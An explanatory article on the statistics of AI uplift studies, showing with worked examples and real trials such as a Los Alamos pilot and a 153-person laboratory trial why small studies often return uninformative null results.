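# Statistical power in small AI uplift studies and how to read their null results

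## What an uplift study measures and what a null result says

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give one group of participants (the treatment arm) a chatbot and leave another group (the control arm) with the tools they would otherwise have, usually an internet search engine. Both groups attempt the same task, and the uplift is the difference in their performance, which can be zero or negative. In AI safety studies, the task stands in for something dangerous, such as a stage of laboratory work or the planning of an attack. The participants are often novices, because the worry is that a chatbot could supply expertise that a person lacks.

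Developers have tied safety commitments to this kind of comparison. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" towards biological threats, and Anthropic to tracking whether its models "significantly help" people to deploy weapons of mass destruction. Answering either question requires knowing what the same people could do without the model. In 2024, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) likewise described its own uplift evaluations as a comparison with existing tools such as internet search.

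### Why researchers test people as well as models

A benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, is fast and easy to repeat, but it measures the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, point out that its score can understate or overstate how much a model helps people. People may get more out of a model than a single question does, since they can work with it for hours and check one model against another. They may also get less, and in that team's own experiment, models working alone often scored higher than novices who had models to help them. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, add that being able to describe a procedure is very different from being able to carry it out, and that untrained people are often held back by a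 lack of skill rather than knowledge. A benchmark also has no control arm, so it can't show whether a model that answers every question correctly gives people anything they couldn't get from a search engine.

Testing people is slow and expensive, so the samples are often small. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 researchers about their uplift studies, whose samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Among studies of hands-on laboratory work, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten participants, and the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, 2026) had 153.

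Nearly all of these studies randomly assign who gets the chatbot. If participants chose for themselves, those who picked the chatbot might also be more practised with computers or more motivated, and any difference in success could come from that. With random assignment, the two arms match on average in every other respect, including traits that nobody measured.

Random assignment balances the arms only on average, so small arms can differ considerably by chance. If eight of 40 recruits have useful past experience, a random split into two arms of 20 will put six or more of those eight in the same arm almost one time in four. Statistical tests account for this kind of chance imbalance, which is why a small study needs a large difference to reach significance, but they do not account for protocol violations. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect more cheating in uplift studies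 than in drug trials, because a control participant who wants the drug probably cannot get it, whereas chatbots are easy to access. If control participants do use one, the arms become more alike and the measured uplift usually shrinks.

### Forty people and eleven successes

A hypothetical study can illustrate the basic statistical terms. It has 40 novices, 20 in each arm, and one task. The researchers choose task completion in advance as their primary endpoint, the single outcome used in the main test.

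| | Succeed | Fail | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment arm (chatbot) | 7 | 13 | 35% | 7/13 = 0.54 |
| Control arm (no chatbot) | 4 | 16 | 20% | 4/16 = 0.25 |

The risk ratio is the AI arm's success rate divided by the control arm's, here 35/20, or 1.75. Vaccaro and colleagues propose this kind of ratio as the main measure of harmful uplift. If nobody in the control arm succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a sign of a wholly new capability. With 20 people per arm, this would happen too often by chance, because even when the true control success rate is 5%, all 20 control participants fail more than one time in three.

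The odds ratio is calculated the same way, but with odds (successes divided by failures). Here it is 0.54/0.25, or about 2.15. The two ratios nearly agree when success is rare, but they differ at rates like these, so reading an odds ratio of 2.15 as a doubling of the success rate overstates the result.

Some studies mark participants' work instead of recording success or failure. For example, judges might mark each participant's written plan out of 100, with an average of 56 for those who used the chatbot and 50 for those who did not. This six-point gap is hard to interpret without knowing how much individual marks vary. The standardised difference, d, divides the gap by the standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation. If the standard deviation is 15 marks, d is 0.4.

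Seven successes against four could be luck. The null hypothesis here is that the chatbot makes no difference to anyone's success. If that is true, the same 11 people would have succeeded in either arm, and random assignment happened to put seven of them in the chatbot arm. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables like this one, calculates how often random assignment would produce a split at least this lopsided. Seven or more of the 11 land in the chatbot arm in 24% of random assignments. Including equally lopsided splits in the other direction raises the figure to 48%.

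That 0.48 is the two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions are true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so it does not mean there is a 48% chance that the chatbot is useless. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first among 25 common ones in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such errors even among people with advanced statistical training.

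Researchers fix a significance level (alpha) in advance, usually 5%, and call a result significant if the p-value is no higher than that. Any other result is a null result. The invented study has a null result. It had four successes in the control arm and seven in the treatment arm, which would have needed 11 for the result to be significant.

A rule of this kind can produce two sorts of error. A false positive is a significant result when the chatbot makes no difference, and alpha limits how often that happens. A false negative is a null result when the chatbot does help. Power is the chance of avoiding a false negative when the true effect is of a stated size. If the chatbot doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, a study with 20 people per arm would reach significance about 19% of the time, so about four in five such studies would return a null result. Behavioural scientists usually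 guard most carefully against false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should reverse this priority, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm.

The usual p-value comes from testing only one effect size, zero. Researchers can run the same test against a doubling, a tripling or any other size, and the sizes that the test does not reject at the 5% level form the 95% confidence interval. Over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect. The interval for the invented study includes effects ranging from hindering people to multiplying their success several times.

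### Two situations behind one phrase

A second invented study has 5,000 people per arm, of whom 1,000 succeed in the control arm and 1,025 in the treatment arm. Its p-value is about 0.53, close to the 0.48 of the small invented study, and a press release could describe both results as "no significant difference". But the large study in effect rules out an uplift of more than about two percentage points, while the small study found a gap of 15 points and was too imprecise to distinguish it from chance. A null result may therefore occur because the effect is small or absent, or because the study is too imprecise to detect a large one, and the p-value alone is not enough to tell which.

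Greenland and colleagues also point out that the effect most compatible with a study's data is the one it observed, whether or not that effect is statistically significant. Readers of null results tend to miss this. For the 40 novices, the observed effect was a risk ratio of 1.75. By a rough calculation, a threefold uplift fits their results about as well as no uplift.

The classic statement of the problem is Altman and Bland's 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. They objected to calling a trial "negative" when its result is not significant, because the word implies that the trial showed there is no difference. Their example was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The researchers' own calculation had apparently shown that they needed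 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland put the trial's power at 5%, no higher than the test's false-positive rate.

That trial was not unusual. Altman and Bland cite a survey of 71 trials with non-significant results published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 and 1979. Only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

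Altman and Bland also noticed that the error does more harm in some settings than in others. A doctor can reasonably decline a new drug until someone shows that it works, since a missed benefit leaves patients where they were. But when the question is whether something is harmful, waiting for proof leaves people exposed to it, and they doubted that an absence of evidence could justify inaction on public health. An uplift study has the form of a drug trial, but it asks the second kind of question because it tests for an effect that people fear.

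### Streptokinase

In a well-documented case from medicine, small trials failed to detect a real effect. From 1959 onwards, researchers tested intravenous streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots, on patients with heart attacks. None of the trials in the 1960s and 1970s had more than 750 patients, and their results appeared to conflict. Altman and Bland count 24 randomised trials of this kind of treatment, only five of which reached statistical significance. When pooled, the same trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths.

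In *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, the ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988) reported a trial large enough to settle the matter, with 17,187 patients in 417 hospitals. Within five weeks, 9.2% of those assigned to streptokinase had died of vascular causes, against 12.0% of those assigned to a placebo infusion. At those death rates, a trial of 750 patients, the upper limit of the earlier trials, would have reached significance only about one time in four. Five significant results in 24 is therefore about what trials of that size would produce with a drug that works.

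*Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992) pooled the streptokinase trials in order of date and found that they first showed a consistent, significant reduction in deaths in 1973, after eight trials and 2,432 patients. The pooled result was highly significant by 1977, but doctors did not widely recommend the treatment until about ten years later, according to *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995). The same paper describes another treatment that looked "effective, safe, simple" but was not, so pooling small trials does not guarantee a right answer.

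Small null results from AI uplift studies may never be pooled as the streptokinase trials were. Those trials tested broadly the same treatment and measured the same outcome, death, so statisticians could combine them. Uplift studies test different models on different tasks with different scoring, and a model may be out of date by the time the next team has recruited its participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these experiments, warns that policymakers cannot aggregate findings across studies that differ in this way.

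### When a null result does count

A null result is evidence that an effect is absent when the study would probably have detected one. In a blog post for Cochrane UK, part of an international network that reviews medical evidence, Martin Burton describes a fairly common outcome of large reviews and trials. There are many patients and no detectable difference, and after the proper tests the reviewers conclude that any effect is trivially small and that nobody needs to study the question further. The title of Altman and Bland's note, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence," is therefore too strong as a general rule.

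The strength of that evidence depends on how often the study would return a null result if the effect were real. A study with 95% power to detect a doubling returns a null result 5% of the time if the doubling is real and 95% of the time if there is no effect, so a null result should reassure anyone who feared a doubling. In the octreotide trial, a null result was about 95% likely whether or not the effect was real, so it should have changed nobody's mind. The invented study of 40 novices is much closer to the octreotide trial, since a null result is about 81% likely if the chatbot doubles the success rate and at least 95% likely if it does nothing. Someone who knows only that the study found "no significant difference" has reason to worry slightly less about a doubling, but the actual counts remove that reason, because seven successes against four fit a doubling slightly better than they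 fit no effect.

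## How to work out the smallest effect a study can detect

The 81% chance that the invented study of 40 people would miss a doubling comes from a power calculation, which needs only the size of the study and a few assumptions. Researchers usually do the calculation before they recruit, to decide how many people they need. Readers can repeat it after publication to find out which effects a study with a null result could have missed.

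### From a true difference to a chance of detecting it

Suppose the chatbot raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. The true difference, or signal, is 20 percentage points, but a single study will usually observe a somewhat larger or smaller gap by chance. If researchers ran the same study thousands of times, the observed gaps would scatter around 20 points. The standard deviation of those gaps is the standard error, which measures the noise.

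The standard error of one arm's success rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of people in the arm. With 20 people per arm, this is 8.9 points for the control arm and 11.0 points for the treatment arm. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(8.9² + 11.0²), or about 14.1 points.

The last value needed is the cut-off, the smallest observed gap that counts as significant. At the usual 5% level, it is 1.96 standard errors from zero. We calculate this standard error as if the chatbot had no effect, using the average success rate of 30% for both arms. This gives a standard error of 14.5 points and a cut-off of 28.4 points.

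So a study of this size has to observe a gap of more than 28 points to detect a true gap of 20. The observed gap would have to exceed the true gap by at least 8.4 points, or 0.59 standard errors, by chance. A normal distribution has 28% of its area beyond that point, so the power is 28%.

With Fisher's exact test, the power is only 19%. The normal approximation treats the observed gap as continuous, but with 20 people per arm the gap can only change in steps of five percentage points. Fisher's test never lets the false-positive rate exceed 5%, and because of these steps the rate is usually well below that. If the true success rate is 30% in both arms, only about 2.5% of studies give a false positive, and this extra strictness reduces power.

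When power is low, the results that reach significance also tend to overstate the true effect. With Fisher's test and 20 people per arm, a gap must be at least 25 percentage points to be significant, so if the true gap is 20 points, every significant result overstates it. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) warn about this general pattern in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* and advise planners to treat published effect sizes as upper bounds.

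### Two formulas for the sample size

If the true difference is exactly at the significance cut-off, 1.96 standard errors from zero, about half of all studies will find a difference above the cut-off, so the power is 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks as the arms grow, so this condition determines the required arm size.

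Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the resulting formulas for two arms of equal size. For a scored outcome, such as marks out of 100, the number of people per arm is

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores and Δ is the difference between the two averages. Since the standardised difference d is Δ/σ, this simplifies to about 15.7/d². A study that aims to detect d = 0.5 needs 63 people per arm, or 64 after a small correction for having to estimate the standard deviation from the data.

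For success rates p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the formula is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first square root is the noise if the chatbot does nothing, and the second is the noise if it has the supposed effect. With 20% and 40%, the formula gives 82 people per arm, or 164 in total, compared with 40 in the invented study. Naqvi and colleagues use a slightly simpler version that gives 79 per arm, while planning for Fisher's exact test raises the figure to about 91. Choosing a different effect size changes the result much more than these variations do.

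Both formulas divide by the square of the difference, so halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. A study that needs 63 people per arm to detect d = 0.5 needs 252 to detect d = 0.25. The rule is only approximate for success rates, because the noise also depends on the rates. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes 294 people per arm, about 3.6 times as many as a rise from 20% to 40%.

The 0.84 corresponds to the conventional 80% power, which accepts a one-in-five chance of missing a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least 95% power at the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, which replaces 0.84 with 1.645 and increases the 82 to 134. Their example of such an effect is a fivefold increase. If 20% of the control group succeeds, a fivefold increase would mean that everyone with the chatbot succeeds, so the smallest worrying effect for a task like this one would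 have to be lower. A stricter significance level raises the 1.96.

Neither formula allows for people who drop out or don't follow their assigned condition. Dropout is easy to handle if it is random. Hickey and colleagues divide the required number by the share expected to stay, so a 15% dropout rate raises the requirement from 82 people per arm to 97. Control participants who use a chatbot are a bigger problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, notes that bonus payments can tempt people to break the study's conditions and that search engines now include AI features. If a quarter of the control arm used a chatbot and benefited as much as the treatment arm, the control success rate would rise from 20% to 25%. The gap between the arms would shrink from 20 points to 15, and the study would need 152 people per arm to detect it.

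### Turning the calculation around

Once a study is over, its size is fixed, and the unknown to solve for is the effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the minimum detectable effect as "the same power calculation in reverse". For a scored outcome with n people per arm, it is roughly 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, or 0.79 when n is 25. With fewer than about 30 people per arm, the correction for estimating the standard deviation starts to matter, and here it raises the result to 0.81.

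The table below assumes 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. The second column covers scored outcomes compared with a t-test, the standard test for two averages. The third and fourth columns cover success-or-failure outcomes compared with Fisher's exact test, assuming 20% of the control arm succeeds.

| People per arm | Smallest detectable standardised difference (d) | Smallest detectable treatment success rate | As a risk ratio |
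|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | none | none |
| 10 | 1.3 | 88% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 67% | 3.4 |
| 25 | 0.81 | 61% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 48% | 2.4 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 39% | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 33% | 1.6 |

A study can sometimes detect effects smaller than these, but not reliably. With 20 people per arm, it has a 19% chance of detecting a doubling, so a null result is weak evidence against any effect much smaller than a rise to 67%.

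Many published uplift studies fall in the upper rows. Vaccaro and colleagues list evaluations with 8, 10 and 25 people per condition that scored outcomes and found no significant difference. Their minimum detectable effects would be about 1.5, 1.3 and 0.8 standard deviations. If individual marks have a standard deviation of 15, the smallest gap the largest of these studies could reliably detect is about 12 marks.

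The size of a chatbot's effect is hard to predict, but education research offers a rough guide. Naqvi and colleagues report that teaching people something typically produces a difference of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations compared with teaching them nothing. The difference between two active forms of teaching is often only 0.1 to 0.3. An uplift study that gives its control arm a search engine is more like the second comparison, since both arms have help. If the true difference were 0.3 standard deviations, a study with 25 people per arm would get a significant result only about 18% of the time.

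A study with a large total sample can also compare much smaller groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of attack planning that recruited 527 people. The researchers divided them among four kinds of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or CBRN) and analysed each kind separately. To test whether a model helps people write a plan from scratch, they compared 35 to 49 people who had the model with 85 to 92 who did not for each kind of weapon.

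For unequal arms, √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) replaces √(2/n). The minimum detectable effect in that study is then 0.50 to 0.56 standard deviations, before any correction for testing many outcomes. Gupta and colleagues also required an increase of at least 10% of the scale to call uplift material. Whether they could reliably detect that increase depends on how much the plans' scores varied. With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, 10 points is about the smallest increase they would detect with 80% power. If the standard deviation were 30, they would miss a 10-point increase more than half the time.

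Researchers should choose the effect size for a power calculation by judging how large an effect would matter, not by using the study's own result. Some researchers insert the difference they have just observed and report the "observed power". Naqvi and colleagues reject this practice because observed power adds nothing to the p-value. A study with a large p-value will always have low observed power, whether it had ten participants or 10,000. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that, when planning trials of AI systems, researchers work out what effect their sample can detect and publish the plan before collecting data.

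### Five people per arm

With five people per arm, the normal approximation is not much use, but there are few enough possible results to count. Suppose four of five people succeed with the chatbot and one of five succeeds without it. Of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten participants for the treatment arm, 26 put at least four of the five successes there, so the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 26/252, or about 0.10. The two-sided value is 0.21, so even success rates of 80% and 20% give a null result.

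Only three outcomes in the chatbot's favour are significant with arms this small: four successes to none, five to none and five to one. If the true success rates are 20% without the chatbot and 80% with it, the control arm will have no successes in 33% of studies and exactly one in 41%. The treatment arm will have at least four successes in 74% and all five in 33%. The power is therefore 0.33 × 0.74 + 0.41 × 0.33, or about 38%. Most studies of this size would miss a chatbot that raised novices' success rate from 20% to 80%.

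The study would not reach 80% power even if everyone in the treatment arm succeeded. The result would be significant only if the control arm had no more than one success, which happens 74% of the time. The first row of the table therefore has no detectable success rate.

*The Likelihood Ratio Test and Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2016) found Fisher's test the least powerful of several tests for small two-by-two tables. Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed. "Unconditional" exact tests drop that restriction and usually have more power, as *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) confirmed across a grid of success rates. They are worth using in studies of moderate size. But with five people per arm, Boschloo's test, one of the best known of them, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.055 for four successes against one. At the two-sided 5% level,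 the same three outcomes are significant with Boschloo's test as with Fisher's. The only way to increase power at this size is to recruit more people or collect more information from each of them.

### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a study of exactly this size at Los Alamos National Laboratory and published it in December 2025. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. The other five had only the internet. Everyone attempted a routine three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a harmless protein. Each day's work depended on the previous day's, and anyone who failed could try a second time.

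| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only | Two-sided p (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.52 |
| Completed all three days within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.00 |

On the first attempt, the ChatGPT arm had three times the success rate of the control arm. Counting second attempts halves the gap, because each person in an arm of five accounts for 20 percentage points of its success rate. The p-values come from applying Fisher's test to the published counts. Romero-Severson and colleagues claim only that their results are consistent with uplift, but the counts are equally consistent with no uplift. They also say that the study lacked the power to reach significance.

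The p-values also don't account for a problem with the design. When volunteers got stuck, a specialist offered help, such as with wording another prompt, so that they would get through as much of the procedure as possible. That was sensible in a pilot meant mainly to learn how to run such a study, but some of the successes may be partly due to the specialist. If control participants needed more help, it would also have narrowed the gap between the two arms. The team warns against treating the control arm's fairly high success rate as ground truth.

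Naqvi and colleagues call it a common error to plan a follow-up study from the effect estimated in a small pilot, because that estimate is so unstable. A follow-up planned from the first-attempt results, for example, would need about 27 people per arm for 80% power with Fisher's test, assuming true success rates of 20% and 60%. If the chatbot raises success only to 40%, the follow-up would need about 91 per arm. The same researchers think a pilot can usefully measure how much scores vary, how many people drop out and how hard recruitment is. A common rule of thumb for measuring variation is about 12 people per group.

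### Should small studies look for mechanisms?

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing from their experience that seeking statistical power, or any formal hypothesis test, "does not make sense for uplift studies". They say that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. To learn how a chatbot changes people's work, they would have researchers record in detail what participants do at each stage, including the number and kinds of mistakes they make, and give those observations as much weight as the success rates. They add that regulators and designers do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer from such studies.

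Their own pilot supports part of this. In the pilot, they tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and speech. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment did not have, and volunteers found the interface distracting. In the final version, which used text and o1, some participants complained that long answers slowed them down. Of the participants who failed on the first attempt, three of the four in the control arm and both in the ChatGPT arm failed on the second day. A count of completed procedures would not have shown any of this. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, treats these failures as more important than the success rates and calls for larger studies.

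A small sample will usually reveal a common problem. If a problem affects half of all users, a sample of five will include at least one affected user 97% of the time. If it affects one user in ten, that falls to 41%. One case is enough to show that the problem exists, so a designer can start fixing it without a control arm or significance test.

Uplift is a different kind of claim because it compares two success rates. In red teaming, testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Gupta and colleagues value this for discovering failures and proving that a capability exists, but they say it cannot show systematic uplift by itself. Many claims about mechanisms also depend on a comparison. For example, the claim that the chatbot helps novices recover from mistakes means that they recover more often with it than without it. To check this, researchers have to compare the study's arms,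 and chance affects the number of recoveries just as it affects the number of completed procedures.

The formulas already account for differences between people, through σ² for scores and p(1 − p) for success rates, so the argument from human variety is also weaker than it looks. When people vary more, a study needs a larger sample to detect the same effect. A decisive study may then be too expensive, but power still matters when interpreting the smaller study that researchers can afford.

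Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a way to choose a sample size without a power calculation. They imagine an attacker who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, and so would try about 100 times. A success that happens once in 100 attempts would then matter, so they propose at least 100 people in the treatment arm. Yet 100 people would include no such success 37% of the time. Even if one appeared, one success in 100 against none in 100 would not be evidence of uplift, since chance alone would put a single success in one arm or the other. The rule helps find rare events, but estimating what the chatbot contributed would still require far more people.

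Whether a study needs to give a "go/no-go" answer depends on how people use it. A pilot that helps a team design better experiments doesn't need to give one. But *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes evidence from these trials as feeding directly into deployment decisions and safety thresholds, and a developer who cites a null result to support a release is treating it as a go/no-go answer. For that use, the study's power matters whether or not the researchers wanted to test a hypothesis. The same guidelines recommend collecting data on mechanisms alongside estimates of the effect, and Vaccaro and colleagues also want both. Neither detailed observation nor adequate power can replace the other, although they compete for the same budget.

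### When people work in teams

The formulas so far assume that each participant provides independent information. That assumption fails when people work together, because teammates share ideas and mistakes. If a chatbot gives one member a good answer, it has in effect given it to the whole team. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore advises researchers to randomly assign whole groups when participants can influence each other. The analysis then has to account for the grouping.

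A team that submits one joint plan counts as one observation, however many people wrote it. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation study that compared teams planning biological attacks with and without a language model and reported a p-value of 0.64. Vaccaro and colleagues list the study with 15 teams, four to six per condition. With so few teams, the minimum detectable effect is between 1.8 and 2.4 standard deviations of the teams' scores, close to the first row of the table.

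When each member of a team has a separate score, the team is worth more than one person but less than its full membership. Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is 0 if teammates resemble each other no more than strangers do, and 1 if they all get the same score. The required number of people grows by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people per team.

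Detecting a doubling from 20% to 40% takes 82 people per arm if their outcomes are independent. If they work in teams of three with an ICC of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4, so each arm needs 115 people, which means 39 teams. If the three teammates always succeed or fail together, the ICC is 1, the design effect is 3, and each arm needs 82 teams, or 246 people. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most ICCs lie between 0 and 0.20. That range comes from settings such as seminar groups, whose members are usually assessed on their own work. The results of teammates who plan something together could easily be more alike.

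Ignoring the grouping makes a study look larger than it is. Naqvi and colleagues give the example of four classrooms with 30 students each. Analyzing them as 120 independent students is invalid, and the effective sample may be only 40 to 60. Adding students to the same classrooms, or members to the same teams, helps less and less. With an ICC of 0.2, a team can never contribute as much information as five independent people, however large it is, so a researcher with money for more participants will usually learn more by putting them in new teams.

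## Why a trial of 153 people was still too small

The trial, published in February 2026, was the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift at the time, with 15 times as many participants as the Los Alamos pilot. Its researchers had calculated in advance that this sample would give them 90% power, but there were only nine successes across both arms, too few to distinguish a chatbot that halves novices' success rate from one that doubles it.

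### The trial and its result

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbot group had that summer's leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Everyone had four hours of chatbot training before being assigned to a group.

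Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given goals but no instructions, and could try each task as often as they liked. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The other two were pipetting accurately and measuring a quantity of RNA. The primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks.

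The trial avoided several problems of earlier small studies. Hong and colleagues registered the primary endpoint before participants started work, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm had produced them. Firewalls blocked chatbots in the control arm. Only four of the 76 control participants reported occasional use of AI tools, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Twenty-five people dropped out or missed too many sessions, but the main analysis kept them in their assigned arms and counted them as not completing the tasks.

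The team replaced the planned significance test with Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. They also lowered the threshold for success at virus production. They made both changes before learning who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen them to favour one result.

| Outcome | Chatbot arm (77 people) | Internet arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p |
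|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three core tasks** | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Cell culture (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
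| RNA measurement | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

The p-values are one-sided because the researchers tested only whether chatbots helped. The chatbot arm did slightly worse on the primary endpoint, but so few people succeeded that the difference means little. If two more people in the chatbot arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

### How the power disappeared

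To choose a sample size, the researchers estimated how often people would succeed at each core task. For the control arm, they assumed 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. They also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production. These assumptions gave an 18.8% chance of completing all three tasks. For the chatbot arm, the same method gave 40.4%.

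The sample-size formula for two success rates then gives about 75 people per arm. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 5% level and asked for 90% power, so 1.645 replaces 1.96 in the formula and 1.28 replaces 0.84. With a two-sided test, they would have needed 92 per arm.

The assumption about cell culture was close, since 55% of the control arm succeeded. But only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production, and five people (6.6%) completed all three tasks. If success at each task had been independent of the others, only about one person would have completed all three. The same people tended to succeed at more than one task, partly because participants had to pass cell culture before they could attempt virus production.

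Outside forecasters also expected more successes than the trial produced. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast success rates were 12% for the control arm and 27% for the chatbot arm. Superforecasters came closest to the actual results, with medians of 8% and 16%, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. If the overall medians had been right, the trial would have had about 76% power, which is less than planned but still reasonable.

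A low control success rate reduces power because it shrinks the difference between the arms more than it shrinks the standard error. Suppose the chatbot doubles the success rate and each arm has 76 people. If 18.8% of the control arm succeeds, the true difference is 18.8 percentage points with a standard error of 7.1 points, so the difference is 2.6 standard errors. If 6.6% succeeds, the difference is 6.6 points with a standard error of 4.8, or only 1.4 standard errors.

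The table below shows how many people the trial would have needed to detect a doubling, calculated with the planning formula and the trial's own one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

| Control success rate | Expected successes with 76 per arm, if chatbots double the rate | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (the plan) | 14 against 29 | 97 |
| 12% (the median forecast) | 9 against 18 | 174 |
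| 6.6% (the result) | 5 against 10 | 351 |

When success is rare, the required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to the control group's success rate. If that rate is a third as high, a trial needs about three times as many people to detect the same risk ratio. The trial's power therefore depends more on the number of successes than on the number of participants.

With five successes in the control arm, the chatbot arm needed at least 13 out of 77 for a significant result. That is a success rate of 16.9%, about 2.6 times the control rate, and gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04. Twelve successes would have given a p-value of 0.06, and ten, double the control arm's count, would have given 0.14.

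After the trial, Hong and colleagues recalculated its power using the observed control rate and found about 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. Only the control rate comes from the data and the effect sizes are hypothetical, so this isn't the circular "observed power" that Naqvi and colleagues reject. The figures are probably somewhat too high. Adding up the probabilities of every significant outcome under the one-sided Fisher's test that the trial used gives about 24% and 59%. The power to detect a doubling of the success rate is about 29%, so roughly seven in ten trials like this one would miss it.

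The researchers say that pilot testing and expert advice led them to underestimate how hard the tasks were. They suggest larger pilots or a longer trial next time. A larger pilot would help estimate the control rate, but if the true rate is 6.6%, a pilot of 20 people would have no successes about one time in four. More time in the laboratory could raise the success rate, but the trial would then answer a slightly different question.

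### Cell culture and partial progress

The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture, where 68.8% of the chatbot arm succeeded compared with 55.3% of the control arm. Because success was common in both arms, the trial could estimate the ratio of their success rates much more precisely than it could for the full sequence. The difference fell just short of significance, with a one-sided p-value of 0.059.

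The difference did reach significance in a per-protocol analysis, which covered only the 128 people who completed nearly all their sessions. Of the 64 people in each arm, 51 succeeded with chatbots and 40 without, a risk ratio of 1.28 with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would give about 0.05.

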